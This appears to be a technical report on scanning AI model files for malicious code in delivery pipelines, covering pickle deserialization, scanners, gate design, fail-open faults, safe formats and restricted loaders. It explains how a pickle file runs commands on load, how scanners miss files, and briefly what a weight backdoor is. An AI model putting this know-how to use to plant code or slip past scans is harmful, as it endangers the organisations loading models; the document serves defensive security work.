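# Security scanning of AI model files in delivery pipelines and compliance processes

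## Model files, delivery pipelines and model scanners

Model scanning is the automated inspection of AI model files for malicious code or unsafe content, normally before anyone opens the files in the software that runs the model. Organisations scan models because few of them build their own from scratch. A team downloads a pre-trained model from a public site such as Hugging Face, the largest model hub, adapts it to its own data, and passes the result to other teams and machines. At each hand-over, a computer opens a file that somebody else wrote. With some file formats, opening the file also runs any code its author put in it, with the access rights of the person or server that opened it.

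Security researchers knew about this problem well before models were shared as widely as they are now. In 2011, Marco Slaviero gave a talk at the Black Hat conference on exploiting pickle, the Python format at the centre of the problem. Tools for checking model files came a decade later. *Never a dill moment* (2021), an article from the security company Trail of Bits, introduced Fickling. Matthieu Maitre's PickleScan followed, and then ModelScan, from the company Protect AI.

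### What a model consists of on disk

A model artifact is any file that ships as part of a model. The largest artifacts hold the weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. There are often billions of them, stored in named arrays called tensors. Among the smaller files, a configuration file gives the number and size of the model's layers, and a tokenizer file holds the table that software uses to split text into the units the model processes. A chat template combines the messages of a conversation into a single string in the format the model requires. Some models also come with Python code, for instance because the standard libraries don't include their architecture.

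Model weights are numbers, but some file formats store them as instructions because it is convenient. While a program runs, the weights belong to a larger object in memory, with layers, settings and links between the parts. Saving turns that object into a row of bytes (serialization), and loading rebuilds it from the bytes (deserialization). *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the formats for this into data-based and code-based ones. A data-based format has a fixed layout, and the loading program only copies values into their places. A code-based format stores a list of steps for rebuilding the object, so it can save almost anything, including kinds of object invented after the format was designed.

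Pickle is the most important code-based format here. Researchers adopted it because it comes with Python and handles custom objects. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes it as the default format for weights in PyTorch, a widely used library for building models.

### How pickle loads an object

A pickle file is a program for a very small virtual machine. The machine reads one instruction at a time and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. Most instructions put a number or a piece of text on the stack, or gather several items into a list. When the machine reaches the STOP instruction, it returns the top item as the loaded object.

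According to the documentation page for Python's *pickle*, a pickle file stores a function's name and the name of its module, but none of the function's code. The computer that loads the file supplies the code. The file can still be dangerous because every Python installation includes functions that run any command or program text they receive.

The same page has a harmless example, a complete pickle file of four short lines:

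```
cos
system
(S'echo hello world'
tR.
```

Loading it goes like this:

| In the file | Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `c`, then `os` and `system` | GLOBAL | Imports the module `os` and fetches its function `system` | the function |
| `(` | MARK | Sets down a marker | the function, marker |
| `S'echo hello world'` | STRING | Adds a piece of text | the function, marker, text |
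| `t` | TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into one bundle of arguments | the function, arguments |
| `R` | REDUCE | Takes both items off, calls the function with the arguments, puts the result back | 0 |
| `.` | STOP | Hands over the top item | empty |

The function `os.system` passes text to the operating system as a command, and the command `echo hello world` prints "hello world" on the screen. The "object" that the user gets back is 0, the operating system's code for a successful command. An attacker would replace `echo hello world` with a command that copies passwords or deletes files, and every other step would stay the same.

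The pickle virtual machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, as Trail of Bits points out, but its GLOBAL and REDUCE instructions let a pickle file import and call Python functions. GLOBAL is dangerous even alone, because importing a module runs the module's top-level code. A pickle file cannot contain a new function, but it can import Python's `exec` and pass it an entire program as text. Qin and colleagues describe a subtler method, in which a pickle file uses instructions that alter objects to change an object that already exists in the running program.

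Injected code can run without disturbing the model. Trail of Bits took a pickle file that held a short list and inserted a command that printed a greeting. When Python loaded the file, it printed the greeting and then returned the list intact. Trail of Bits also altered a PyTorch model built from the library's official tutorial so that, on loading, it listed the files in the current folder and sent them to a remote server. Checking that a downloaded model works would therefore not reveal what else it did. Python's documentation tells users to unpickle only data they trust.

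### Formats that store weights as data

Hugging Face created safetensors to replace pickle for storing weights. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of the header that follows. The header is written in JSON (a plain-text notation for names and values) and lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file is raw numbers. The format has no instructions for importing or calling anything, so a loader that follows the layout runs no code from the file. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, a 100-megabyte limit on the header stops a malformed file from exhausting the computer's memory. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* describes how a program can inspect the list of tensors over the web without downloading the weights.

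GGUF comes from ggml, a project that makes software for running trained models. The format's specification, *gguf.md*, defines a file as a header, a set of labelled values, a list of tensors and then the tensor data, padded so that a computer can map it straight into memory. The specification leaves a description of the model's computation for a future version, so the program that runs the model must already implement its architecture.

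Unlike safetensors, GGUF packs everything into one file, including the tokenizer and chat template. The chat template is written in Jinja, a template language with loops and conditions. Loading the weights does not run the template, but formatting a conversation does. A GGUF file therefore stores its weights as data but can also contain instructions.

Safetensors is now the default format for distributing models on Hugging Face, and the project joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026 (Hugging Face, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026). Pickle is still in use, however. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories (the folders in which publishers keep a model's files), all dated from between July 2025 and June 2026 and with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They searched for 13 file extensions that can conceal pickle instructions and found 10,125 candidate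 files. Hugging Face had a valid pickle scan result for 8,859 of these, which the team took as proof of the format. They checked the other 1,266 themselves and found that 685 used pickle, 580 did not, and one was inaccessible. In total, 929 repositories (9.3%) contained 9,544 pickle-based models. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular of the models had 7.2 million downloads a month.

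The 9.3% figure includes any repository with at least one pickle file, even if the repository also has a safetensors copy of the same weights. It therefore measures how often a downloader could encounter pickle, and probably overstates how often anyone has to load it. But the sample covers only new and popular public repositories. It excludes older models and those that companies keep private, and pickle may well be more common in both groups.

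### How a static scanner reads a file

A static scanner examines a file without loading it. For pickle, the scanner first has to find the instructions, because a model file is often an archive with one or more pickle streams inside. The package page *Fickling* lists eight layouts for PyTorch files alone, and some files are valid in more than one. If the scanner unpacks a file differently from the library that loads it, the scanner may check the wrong bytes or none.

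Next the scanner lists the instructions without carrying them out. Python includes a module for this, `pickletools`, which Hugging Face uses for its own import check. Fickling also simulates the pickle machine, writing each call as text instead of making it. This produces a short Python program equivalent to the pickle file. For the list that Trail of Bits doctored, the program has one line that builds the list and an extra line that calls `eval`, which runs text as code, on the command that prints the greeting.

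The scanner then searches the instructions for the names of everything the file imports. The "hello world" file imports only `os.system`. The scanner compares these names with a list, and tools differ in this step.

Protect AI's *ModelScan* describes a program that reads a model file byte by byte, searches for unsafe code signatures and ranks each finding from low to critical. The program uses a denylist, so it flags the names on its list and lets all others through. It also covers formats of the TensorFlow and Keras libraries, where the dangerous items can be operations inside the model that read or write files on the computer.

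Fickling uses an allowlist, so it flags everything that its list leaves out. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* gives the argument for this choice. A complete denylist would have to name every dangerous import in virtually every Python library, and nobody can write that list. An allowlist only has to name the imports that ordinary models need, and the company found that popular models mostly share the same few. It drew up its list from 3,000 pickle files in leading Hugging Face repositories. To qualify, an import must be unable to:

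- run code or lead to code running, in any form;
- read or set the attributes or items of an object;
- import other Python objects or get hold of ones already in memory;
- start another round of deserialization, even indirectly.

PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, has both kinds of list, and some names appear on neither. Hugging Face therefore reports results in three grades. Of the 8,859 scanned files in the survey by Qin and colleagues, 5,840 had the label "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". PickleScan bases these labels on names, so a file marked "unsafe" may be harmless.

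The last step of a scan is the report. PickleScan's package page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, shows one for a demonstration model named "totally-harmless-model". It gives the location of the pickle stream, the import found (`eval`) and a count of one file scanned, one infected and one dangerous import. It does not show what the file does with `eval`. The same import can have harmless or malicious uses. For example, many image-detection models use `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object, to rebuild themselves, but attackers can use it too. A scanner that checks only the names of imports cannot distinguish these uses, so choosing which imports to flag means trading missed attacks against false alarms. DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, is meant to avoid this trade-off by recording how the file uses each import and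 having a language model assess the record.

### Code, backdoors and answers

People use the phrase "model scanning" for three quite different jobs. The search for code in model files is the one described so far.

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model's weights. The model works normally until a certain trigger appears in the input, then gives the output the attacker chose. The weights contain no instructions for a scanner to find, and a backdoored model can be stored in a flawless safetensors file. Detecting a backdoor requires analysing the weights statistically or observing the model as it runs.

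Prompt testing means sending prompts to a running model and checking its answers for problems such as harmful advice or leaked personal data. The tester has to load the model first, so it makes sense to scan the files for code before loading them.

In the rest of this report, "model scanning" means searching model files for code. The report covers backdoor detection where a rule or product includes it, but not prompt testing.

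### Where a scan sits in a delivery pipeline

Most software teams release software through a continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipeline instead of copying programs onto servers by hand. When a developer submits a change, the pipeline automatically builds, tests and packages the program, then releases the new version if every step succeeds. Models can be delivered the same way, in which case the change is a finished training run or a new version of someone else's model.

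A gate is a pipeline step that stops the release unless a stated condition is met. Scanners fit this role easily, because every command-line program ends by returning a number, its exit code, and pipelines normally treat anything except zero as a failure. Purser, a little-known scanner that serves here only as an illustration, documents a job of a few lines for the pipeline service GitLab, in which a bad model fails the build through the exit code alone. The codes have no common standard:

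| Exit code | ModelScan | PickleScan | Purser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | nothing found | nothing found | pass, or pass with a warning |
| 1 | problem found | malware found | problem found |
| 2 | scan failed | scan failed | blocked by policy |
| 3 | no supported files | not used | error |
| 4 | wrong usage | not used | not used |

ModelScan's published table of supported formats does not include safetensors, so a folder containing only safetensors files would presumably return code 3, and a simple gate would block the models least likely to carry code. If a team changes the gate to block only on code 1, it will also let through every file on which the scan failed.

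A model registry is an organisation's internal store of model versions for deployment. It gives the organisation one place to check the models it runs and block any that fail. Protect AI's *Announcing ModelScan* recommends scanning files before they enter the registry. It also recommends scanning downloaded models before loading them, new models after training, and every model again just before deployment, in case somebody has tampered with the stored copy.

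Comparing digests can also catch that kind of tampering. A digest is a short string calculated from a file's contents with a cryptographic method, and changing any byte of the file changes the string. The common method SHA-256 produces 64 characters, and its digest for the source archive of PickleScan 1.0.4 begins `a2b85b1e`. If the gate records the digest of the file it scanned, the deployment step can recompute it and refuse a file that does not match. On Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many servers, Purser can optionally reject any workload that refers to an unapproved model digest. A matching digest proves only that two files are the same, not that they are safe.

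The perimeter is the set of systems and locations that an organisation controls or has formally approved for its data. It can include a rented cloud account but usually excludes a supplier's website. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all run on the machine that holds the file, so they can scan a model without it leaving the perimeter. A scanning service in a vendor's cloud needs a copy of the file to inspect it, which the organisation may not be allowed to send if the model was trained on confidential data.

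## The case for blocking any model that has not passed a scan

The strictest scanning policy blocks every model that has not passed a scan. Its supporters treat a downloaded model as third-party software. Companies already check the open-source libraries that go into their products, and loading a model can run a stranger's code just as installing a library can.

Microsoft has told its customers that "models are just software". On the company's Defender for Cloud blog, parulseth (2026) wrote in *New innovations in Microsoft Defender* that a model "must be governed like any other dependency", so a company should scan and validate it before use and keep monitoring it afterwards. Microsoft's *Defending the AI Era* gives the policy as "If a model hasn't been scanned, it shouldn't be pushed", where pushing means uploading to a registry. Microsoft's own Defender model scanner entered public preview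 on 1 April 2026, at no extra charge to customers of one of its security plans.

Without blocking, a scan report helps only if somebody reads it before anybody loads the model, and a warning that arrives the next morning may be too late. Enforcing the rule in the registry also avoids relying on every data scientist to remember to run a scan.

The comparison with libraries is weaker when it comes to scanning, because a scanner can look up a library's name and version in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. JFrog, which sells software repositories and scanners, offers no such lookup for models, according to the feature table in its *ML Models*. A model scanner mostly has to rely on the file's contents, so a pass means only that it detected nothing bad. The premise that models are "just software" also supports running them in isolated virtual machines, as Microsoft does in its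 own cloud, so that any code the scan missed can do less harm.

### One model at five checkpoints

Suppose a bank wants to sort customer messages by topic. A data scientist finds a suitable model on Hugging Face and plans to fine-tune it (train it further) on the bank's own messages. The bank has five chances to check the model between the download and the last day of use.

Incoming model files belong in quarantine, a storage area that only the scanning job can read. HiddenLayer, which sells a model scanner, describes a request-and-approve workflow. A data scientist requests a model through a form on GitHub, a site for storing code and running pipelines. Submitting the form starts a pipeline that scans the model. If the model passes, the pipeline copies it to an approved store, such as a registry or a cloud folder, for the data scientist to collect. If it fails, the pipeline flags the request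 for people to investigate. HiddenLayer suggests blocking access to Hugging Face across the company so that nobody can bypass the form.

Other companies put a proxy at this point. The data scientist's tools request the model from the proxy, which fetches it from Hugging Face if the company's rules allow. Cloudsmith's *Extend EPM policies to Hugging Face artifacts* has sample rules for a commercial proxy of this kind. One rule quarantines any model that Hugging Face's scanners have marked unsafe, without the proxy doing any scanning itself. A log keeps each scanner's full output.

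JFrog is moving in the same direction. During 2026 it has been withdrawing the feature that let its scanner, Xray, block downloads from outside repositories, and replacing it with a product that decides from a package's metadata before the download starts. JFrog's main reason is that a scanner can analyse a file only once it is already in the customer's cache. Checking metadata is faster, but the bank then relies on somebody else's analysis of the file.

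The fine-tuning job is the first of the bank's programs to load the model, so it should begin by confirming that its copy matches the approved one. The new files it produces need their own scan, because a compromised library or training script could add code while saving them. Palo Alto Networks' *How to Integrate Prisma AIRS Model Scanning in CI CD Pipeline* recommends scanning here, in the pipeline's test stage, alongside the software tests. Each new model version triggers a scan, which reports PASS or FAIL in the job's log, and a failure blocks the deployment stage. However, a scan in the test stage comes too late to protect the fine-tuning machine from malicious code in a downloaded model.

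Microsoft puts its gate before the push to the registry. The developer adds a Defender command to the pipeline, and the command scans the model's files and lists the problems in each. It also uploads the results to Defender for Cloud, where the security team can see them. If the model fails the scan, the push stops, so no other team in the bank will find the model in the registry and build on it.

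Deployment is the last stage before the model handles customer messages. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration*, the manual for a scanner called ModelAudit, describes a strict mode for this stage in which any warning blocks the release. If the bank has already scanned exactly these files, it can compare their digests instead of scanning again, which takes far less work. If the check fails, the new release is blocked and the current version stays in service.

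Models are rescanned after they pass, because a rule written in June may flag an unchanged model that passed in March. Microsoft scans registries weekly and attaches its findings to the relevant model. If it is highly confident that it has found malware, it also alerts the customer's security operations team. Promptfoo's example scan runs at 2 a.m. on Sundays and opens a ticket listing any critical problems. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes scans of public Hugging Face models every few hours.

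The blocking policies in JFrog's *Detect Shadow AI* apply to future downloads of a model, so a finding that arrives after deployment does not stop the copies already running. To remove them, the bank needs a list of where it has deployed each digest and somebody with the authority to take a service down.

| Vendor | Where the vendor places the scan | What a failure stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HiddenLayer | On request, before the model enters the organisation | The copy to the approved store |
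| Palo Alto Networks | In the test stage, after the build | The deployment stage |
| Microsoft | In the build, before the push; then weekly in the registry | The push (the weekly scan reports and alerts) |
| Promptfoo | At each proposed change, at each merge, weekly, and before production | The change or release, depending on severity |

These recommendations differ mainly because the vendors have different kinds of models in mind. HiddenLayer's workflow is for models that somebody else made, and Palo Alto Networks' is for models that a team builds itself. The bank in the example uses both kinds, so it needs both workflows. Microsoft's weekly scan is a useful backstop, but it can't be the gate, since a newly uploaded model could presumably wait up to seven days for its first scan.

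### A worked pipeline

The pseudocode below covers intake, the push and deployment for one downloaded model. The names and version numbers are invented.

```
# FETCH JOB: internet access, no access to the registry
source   = "example-org/message-sorter"
revision = "3f9c2e71..."              # full commit ID, never "main"
folder   = download every file of source at revision
           (load none of them; then make the folder read-only)
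manifest = sorted list of (path, size, SHA-256) for every file
digest   = SHA-256 of manifest

# SCAN JOB: no internet access, no passwords or keys
run scanner version 1.4.2 on folder, time limit 30 minutes
write report.sarif

# DECISION JOB: holds the signing key, never parses the model
unread = files in manifest that no check covered
open   = blocking findings in report.sarif, minus those with
         an unexpired exception for this digest

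if the scan crashed, timed out or left no report:  verdict = ERROR
else if unread is not empty:                       verdict = ERROR
else if open is not empty:                         verdict = BLOCKED
else:                                              verdict = ALLOWED

statement = sign(digest, source, revision, verdict, time,
                 scanner version, policy version,
                 SHA-256 of report.sarif)
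store statement and report.sarif

if verdict is not ALLOWED:
    notify the requester and the security team; exit 1
copy folder, manifest and statement to the registry

# DEPLOYMENT JOB: later, on another machine
fetch folder, manifest and statement from the registry
require: the signature on statement is valid
require: statement says ALLOWED
require: a manifest rebuilt from folder has the digest in statement
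load the model
```

A commit ID identifies one exact state of a repository, while the name `main` refers to the publisher's latest upload, so the files it points to can change.

A model usually consists of several files, so the pipeline calculates a digest for each file, writes the digests in a sorted list, and calculates one digest for the list. Changing, adding, removing or renaming a file changes that final digest.

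The signed statement, called an attestation, records which check ran on files with a given digest and what the result was. The decision job signs it with a private key, and any machine with the matching public key can check the signature. The deployment job therefore doesn't have to trust the registry. If somebody replaces the weights there, the digests won't match, and if somebody edits the statement, the signature becomes invalid. The pipeline also signs refusals, since auditors may want to see them.

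The three outcomes follow Palo Alto Networks' *Viewing Scan Results*, where ERROR means the scan reached no verdict. Many simple gates have only pass and fail, so someone has to decide, often without noticing, whether an unfinished scan counts as a pass or a fail.

The report is in SARIF, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format. SARIF is an open standard for the output of programs that examine files without running them. A short report on a bad pickle file might look like this:

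```
{ "version": "2.1.0",
  "runs": [{
    "tool": {"driver": {"name": "example-scanner", "version": "1.4.2"}},
    "invocations": [{"executionSuccessful": true}],
    "results": [{
      "ruleId": "pickle-unsafe-import",
      "level": "error",
      "message": {"text": "Imports os.system"},
      "locations": [{"physicalLocation":
        {"artifactLocation": {"uri": "model.pkl"}}}]
    }]
  }]
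}
```

For each run, a SARIF file identifies the tool and lists its results, each with a rule, a severity level, a message and a location. Other software can read this format, so GitHub can display the findings next to the change that caused them, and a gate can count the results marked "error" regardless of which scanner produced them. The model scanners from HiddenLayer, Microsoft, Promptfoo and JFrog can all write SARIF. *Scan Your ML Models* documents the JFrog command for this, which is still in beta.

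However, an empty list of results could mean either that the scanner read every file and found nothing or that it read no files. The field `executionSuccessful` helps to distinguish the two, but SARIF lets a tool omit `invocations`, the part that contains this field. The pipeline above therefore compares the files covered by the scan with the manifest.

### Exit codes that stop nothing

Scanners return a failing exit code under different conditions. According to HiddenLayer's *Command-Line Arguments*, the company's command-line scanner returns 0 by default whether or not it detects anything, and returns a failing code only for an internal error. A pipeline with the default settings would therefore continue even if the scanner found malware. The option `--detections-are-errors` corrects this. Microsoft's Defender tool has a similar option, `--defender-break`, for critical problems. According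 to Palo Alto Networks' *Scanning Models*, that company's command-line tool fails by default when a model is unsafe, and has a separate option, `--block-on-errors`, for scans that go wrong.

The pipeline can also discard a correct exit code. In Promptfoo's example for proposed changes, the scan command ends in `|| true`, which turns every result into success. A later step reads the saved reports, fails the job if any file has a critical problem, and lets warnings through with a message. This can work, but the gate depends on the reports being complete. The example names each report after its model file and ignores the folder, so `a/model.pkl` and `b/model.pkl` share one report. The second scan overwrites the first, and the job passes if only the first file was malicious.

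Microsoft's *CI/CD in pipeline-scanning with Defender for Cloud CLI* has sample pipelines for container images (bundles of a program with everything it needs to run). They contain the settings `break: false` and `continue-on-error: true`, either of which lets a release go ahead after a bad scan. These settings are sensible for a trial, but a team that copies the samples may wrongly assume that the scan can stop a release.

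A subtler fault is a script that misreads the scanner's response. Palo Alto Networks' sample script looks for a list called `findings` and treats a missing list as an empty one. The example response in the company's *Understanding Model Security Rules* puts the problems in a list called `violations`, so the script would print PASS even though the response's overall outcome is FAIL. The two examples use different client libraries, so customers may never meet this mismatch, but any change in a response format could have the same effect. To find such faults, a team can test the real pipeline with a harmless file that the scanner should flag, and check that the release stops. It makes sense to repeat the test after every change to the scanner or the pipeline.

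### Files that the scanner did not read

A gate fails open if it lets a model through when the scan could not be completed, and fails closed if it blocks the model. A policy of blocking any model that has not passed a scan requires a gate that fails closed. In practice, many gates fail open for some files, usually because someone treated a scan that could not read the file as a scan that found no problems.

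The program securegit, which can call ModelScan, treats some unscanned models as clean. When ModelScan returns exit code 3, meaning "no supported files", securegit converts it into an empty list of findings, as it would for a clean model. This is reasonable for a folder of text documents, but it effectively passes a model in an unsupported format. A scanner's own output can also make unscanned files look clean. *PoC for Huntr Report* describes how, after an update to another library, ModelScan printed "No issues found" for files it had failed to scan, though its exit code still signalled a failure.

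Scanning products also have limits that leave some files unscanned. Microsoft's *AI model security (Preview)* gives a limit of 10 GB per file for the weekly registry scan. Publishers usually split large models into smaller files, but a GGUF file often holds a whole model and can easily exceed that limit. The scan also doesn't support registries that use a private link, a connection that keeps traffic off the public internet, so some of the most carefully isolated registries can't use it. Palo Alto Networks' scanner handles up to 1,000 files at a time. JFrog's detection of malicious models covers its Hugging Face repositories, but not models that Xray only recognises among other files. The bank's own fine-tuned model could fall into the second group, in which case it would be listed in the inventory but not scanned for malicious code.

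Several vendors let customers choose what happens to files the scanner has not read. Jenkins' *HiddenLayer Model Scanner*, a plugin for the pipeline software Jenkins, has one setting to fail on unsupported files and another to fail at a chosen severity. JFrog's Xray has a "Block Unscanned Artifacts" option, which JFrog's *XRAY* tells customers to switch on together with the option to block downloads. JFrog's *Allow Download of Blocked Artifacts* says that an administrator can override the block on flagged files but not the one on unscanned files. The stricter rule for unscanned files is defensible, because an administrator who overrides the block on a flagged file at least knows what the scanner found.

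When a gate fails closed, any scan timeout can block a release. In July 2026 JFrog fixed a fault that could prevent downloads because an unrelated scan had failed, even where the customer's policy didn't require that scan. A team with a deadline may respond to such blocks by switching off the gate. A separate ERROR verdict makes this less likely, because the pipeline can retry the scan before involving anyone. Promptfoo's example allows three attempts of up to ten minutes each. The file stays in quarantine during the retries, without being labelled malicious.

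### Scanning one file and deploying another

A scan result applies only to the bytes the scanner read. Palo Alto Networks' sample pipeline scans a single named file, `my_model.pkl`. If the deployment step then packages the entire folder, the other files reach production unscanned.

Promptfoo's examples choose which files to scan by their extensions. The GitHub version lists 13, including `.bin` and `.pt`, which are both common for PyTorch models. The versions for three other pipeline services omit those two, so a team that copied one of them would never scan a changed `pytorch_model.bin`. The scan can also miss models kept in Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code. Git projects usually store very large files separately and leave a short text pointer in their place. GitHub's standard download step fetches only the pointer by default, and Promptfoo's example doesn't change that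 setting, so the scanner may receive a few lines of text instead of the weights.

The publisher can also change a model after the bank has approved it. Palo Alto Networks' scanner fetches the latest version from Hugging Face unless the customer names a specific one. If the bank scans the latest version on Monday and deploys the latest version on Thursday, it may run files that nobody scanned. The bank can prevent this by naming the same commit for the scan and the deployment, or by keeping an internal copy. The scan log must also identify the commit. Palo Alto Networks' description of its log gives `main` as the sample value for the model's version, and an investigator could not determine from that which files the scanner read.

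A digest can show whether the model being deployed is the one that was scanned, provided the scanner and the deployment job use the same kind of digest. HiddenLayer's command-line scanner calculates digests only if the customer adds an option. The file fingerprint in Palo Alto Networks' sample response is 40 characters long, too short for a SHA-256 digest. A pipeline that calculates its own digests, like the one above, avoids both problems. JFrog's *Block Downloads from Cached Remote Repositories* describes a rule that can also help, by making the repository software block a stored package if its SHA-256 digest differs from the one in JFrog's catalogue.

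An attack in May 2026 suggests that scanners should read every file in a repository. A Hugging Face repository posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text, and copied its description almost word for word. It contained a malicious file, `loader.py`, which fetched password-stealing software on Windows computers (The Hacker News, 2026). The instructions were to run either that file or a script called `start.bat`. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list within 18 hours and recorded more than 240,000 downloads, according to heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository*.

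A scan of the weights alone would have missed `loader.py`, as would a scan using Palo Alto Networks' example filter for large repositories, which includes only `.bin` and `.json` files. Even a scanner that opens every file must be able to judge ordinary Python code and Windows scripts, and general malware scanners and code reviewers are better suited to that than a pickle scanner. A check on the publisher might have worked better here. Palo Alto Networks has a rule, aimed at lookalike names, that accepts models only from organisations that Hugging Face has verified. None of these checks would have helped an employee who downloaded the repository straight to a laptop, which is the best argument for HiddenLayer's advice to block direct access.

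### Warnings and exceptions

Most gates block a model for some findings and only warn about others. Palo Alto Networks lets customers choose, for each rule, whether a violation fails the model or is only recorded.

How many files a gate blocks depends heavily on its threshold. In the survey by Qin and colleagues, a gate that blocked only files labelled "unsafe" would have stopped 0.2% of the scanned pickle files. Blocking those labelled "caution" as well would have raised that to 34% and left someone to review more than 3,000 files.

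JFrog's *Part 5*, a lesson from a workshop on its scanner, recommends starting with notifications, watching which teams and components the rules would affect, and then switching to blocking. This is a good way to avoid strong opposition from teams, but the rules block nothing during the trial, and a trial without an end date can easily become permanent. A team could instead block confirmed malware and unscanned files from the first day, and run only the disputed rules in warning mode.

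Any blocking gate will sometimes stop a model that the organisation has good reason to use. The organisation then needs a way to make exceptions, or people will bypass the gate. JFrog, which calls these exceptions ignore rules and waivers, lets a customer suppress a finding permanently or for a set period, such as 30 days, after which the block returns automatically. The customer can also limit the suppression to a particular file or build. The finding stays in the audit log in every case. According to JFrog's *Create Ignore Rule*, the person who creates the rule must write a note explaining it, but the expiry date is optional.

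An exception should have an expiry date and a named owner who has to justify it again when it expires. Without an owner, the easiest response to an expiring exception is to renew it. An exception should also cover as little as possible. The worked pipeline ties each exception to one finding and one digest, so it doesn't apply to a new version of the model and somebody has to look again.

Some products make narrow exceptions difficult. Palo Alto Networks' checks for unknown operators and suspicious components don't let customers approve individual ones. A customer who trusts a single custom component has to switch the rule to "Allowing" for the whole security group (the set of rules that applies to a class of models), which also stops the rule from blocking any other model in the group. Cloudsmith's sample rule for trusted publishers makes a broader exception. It has the highest priority and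 lets models from listed publishers skip all later checks, including the one for unsafe files. Cloudsmith says this avoids redundant checks on known sources such as NVIDIA and Microsoft, but a publisher's account can be stolen, which is when the scan is most useful. The list would be safer if it waived only the rules about who the publisher is.

### The scanner as a risk

A scanner is third-party software too, and most vendors' examples install it with less care than they recommend for models. Palo Alto Networks' and Promptfoo's example pipelines install whichever version is newest, and HiddenLayer's runs the image labelled `latest`. Two of Microsoft's examples download a program and run it without checking its digest against a published one. The reasoning for blocking unscanned models also applies to the scanner, so it should go through intake too.

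An unpinned scanner also makes verdicts hard to reproduce. If a model passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday, the team can't easily tell whether the model or the scanner changed. Pinning the version solves that, but an old scanner may miss new attacks. The usual compromise is to pin the version, update it on a schedule after running the known test files, and include the version in every signed verdict. If someone finds a serious flaw in a scanner, the organisation can then list the models that the faulty version approved and rescan them.

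The scanner's privileges matter because it opens files that an attacker may have written. A flaw in the code that unpacks an archive could let an attacker use a malicious model to take control of the scanner. The damage then depends on what else the scan job can reach. In Microsoft's samples, the scan job also holds the client secret for the organisation's Defender account, which the tool needs to send its results. Scanners that depend on a vendor's cloud generally need a similar credential. The worked pipeline gives the scan job no keys and no internet access. A compromised scanner could therefore still write a false report, but it could not sign a verdict, push to the registry or send the bank's model to anybody.

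## The case for safe formats, restricted loaders and signed models

A gate that blocks unscanned models still depends on the scanner recognising attacks. Many security specialists would rather remove the opportunity for an attack. If a company accepts only file formats that can't carry code, or opens pickle files only with a loader that refuses unexpected functions, nobody has to decide whether code is malicious. If it also runs only models from signers it has chosen, files from anyone else should never reach the loader.

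In joint guidance last updated in March 2026, the cyber agencies of eight countries, including Australia, Japan, the UK and the US, recommend formats with no executable content and loading options such as PyTorch's weights-only mode. They expect these methods to have significant downsides only rarely, so they want organisations to use them wherever possible. They also recommend checking models with digests and digital signatures. The advice on formats holds for most models, but not for some widely used kinds.

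### Accepting data and converting the rest

The bank from the earlier example could refuse any weights that aren't in safetensors. Its pipeline would have to look inside each file, because anyone can rename a pickle file `model.safetensors`. A short check reads the header's length from the first eight bytes, parses the header as JSON, and confirms that the tensors it lists fill the rest of the file exactly. Unlike a search for dangerous imports, this check doesn't require a list of known attacks.

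Publishers often already provide a copy in a safe format. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that Hugging Face repositories containing pickle models had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, of which 1.7 billion were from repositories that also contained safetensors files. The two formats don't always hold the same model, but in many cases the bank's fetch job could take only the safetensors file. Repositories with only pickle models still had over 400 million downloads a month.

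For those, the bank can convert the weights itself:

1. Start a temporary machine with no internet access, no passwords and no other models on it.
2. Load the pickle file there, in weights-only mode if possible, and collect the named tensors.
3. Write the tensors to a new safetensors file, copy that file out and delete the machine.
4. On another machine, check the new file's layout and test the model, using architecture code from a library that the bank already trusts.

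The isolation matters because opening the pickle file in step 2 may run any malicious code in it. That code can't pass into the safetensors file as instructions, but it could alter the weights before the job writes them. Weights-only mode prevents this for the files it can load.

Conversion also drops everything that isn't a tensor, so someone has to supply code that rebuilds the rest of the model. The standard libraries include that code for common text models, but converting a model that depends on its own library's classes can become a small software project.

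### Loading pickle through an allowlist

A restricted loader checks the functions and classes that a pickle file references against an allowlist while loading the file. An allowlist scanner makes a similar check beforehand, in a separate program that may unpack the file differently from the library. The restricted loader checks the same bytes that the library loads, and if it finds a function or class that isn't on the list, it stops the load instead of writing a warning.

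PyTorch's weights-only mode is the most common restricted loader, since it has been the default from version 2.6. It permits a short list of PyTorch functions, enough to rebuild tensors and ordinary containers, and refuses everything else. Users can add to the list or turn the mode off. To enforce the mode, a pipeline can require a recent PyTorch version and reject any code that passes `weights_only=False`. This check has to cover installed libraries as well as the company's own code.

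Fickling's import hook applies its allowlist during loading. A program turns it on with one line, `fickling.hook.activate_safe_ml_environment()`, which replaces Python's normal pickle loader. The new loader raises an error as soon as it reaches an import that isn't on the list. The hook protects only the programs that run this line, so a company would benefit from putting it in the startup code that all its loading jobs share. Users can extend the list for files they trust, though Trail of Bits mainly advises avoiding pickle altogether.

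PickleBall, a research tool, makes a separate allowlist for each library. Kellas and colleagues reasoned that the library's source code already defines what kind of object a model should be. A harmless file should need only the functions that rebuild that object. PickleBall starts from the model's class and works outwards:

- If a class has its own method for pickling, PickleBall reads which function that method returns. It adds the function to a list of permitted imports and to a shorter list of permitted calls, then queues the classes of the function's arguments.
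- If a class has no such method, PickleBall permits the import of the class and queues its subclasses and the classes of its attributes.
- The process ends when the queue is empty.

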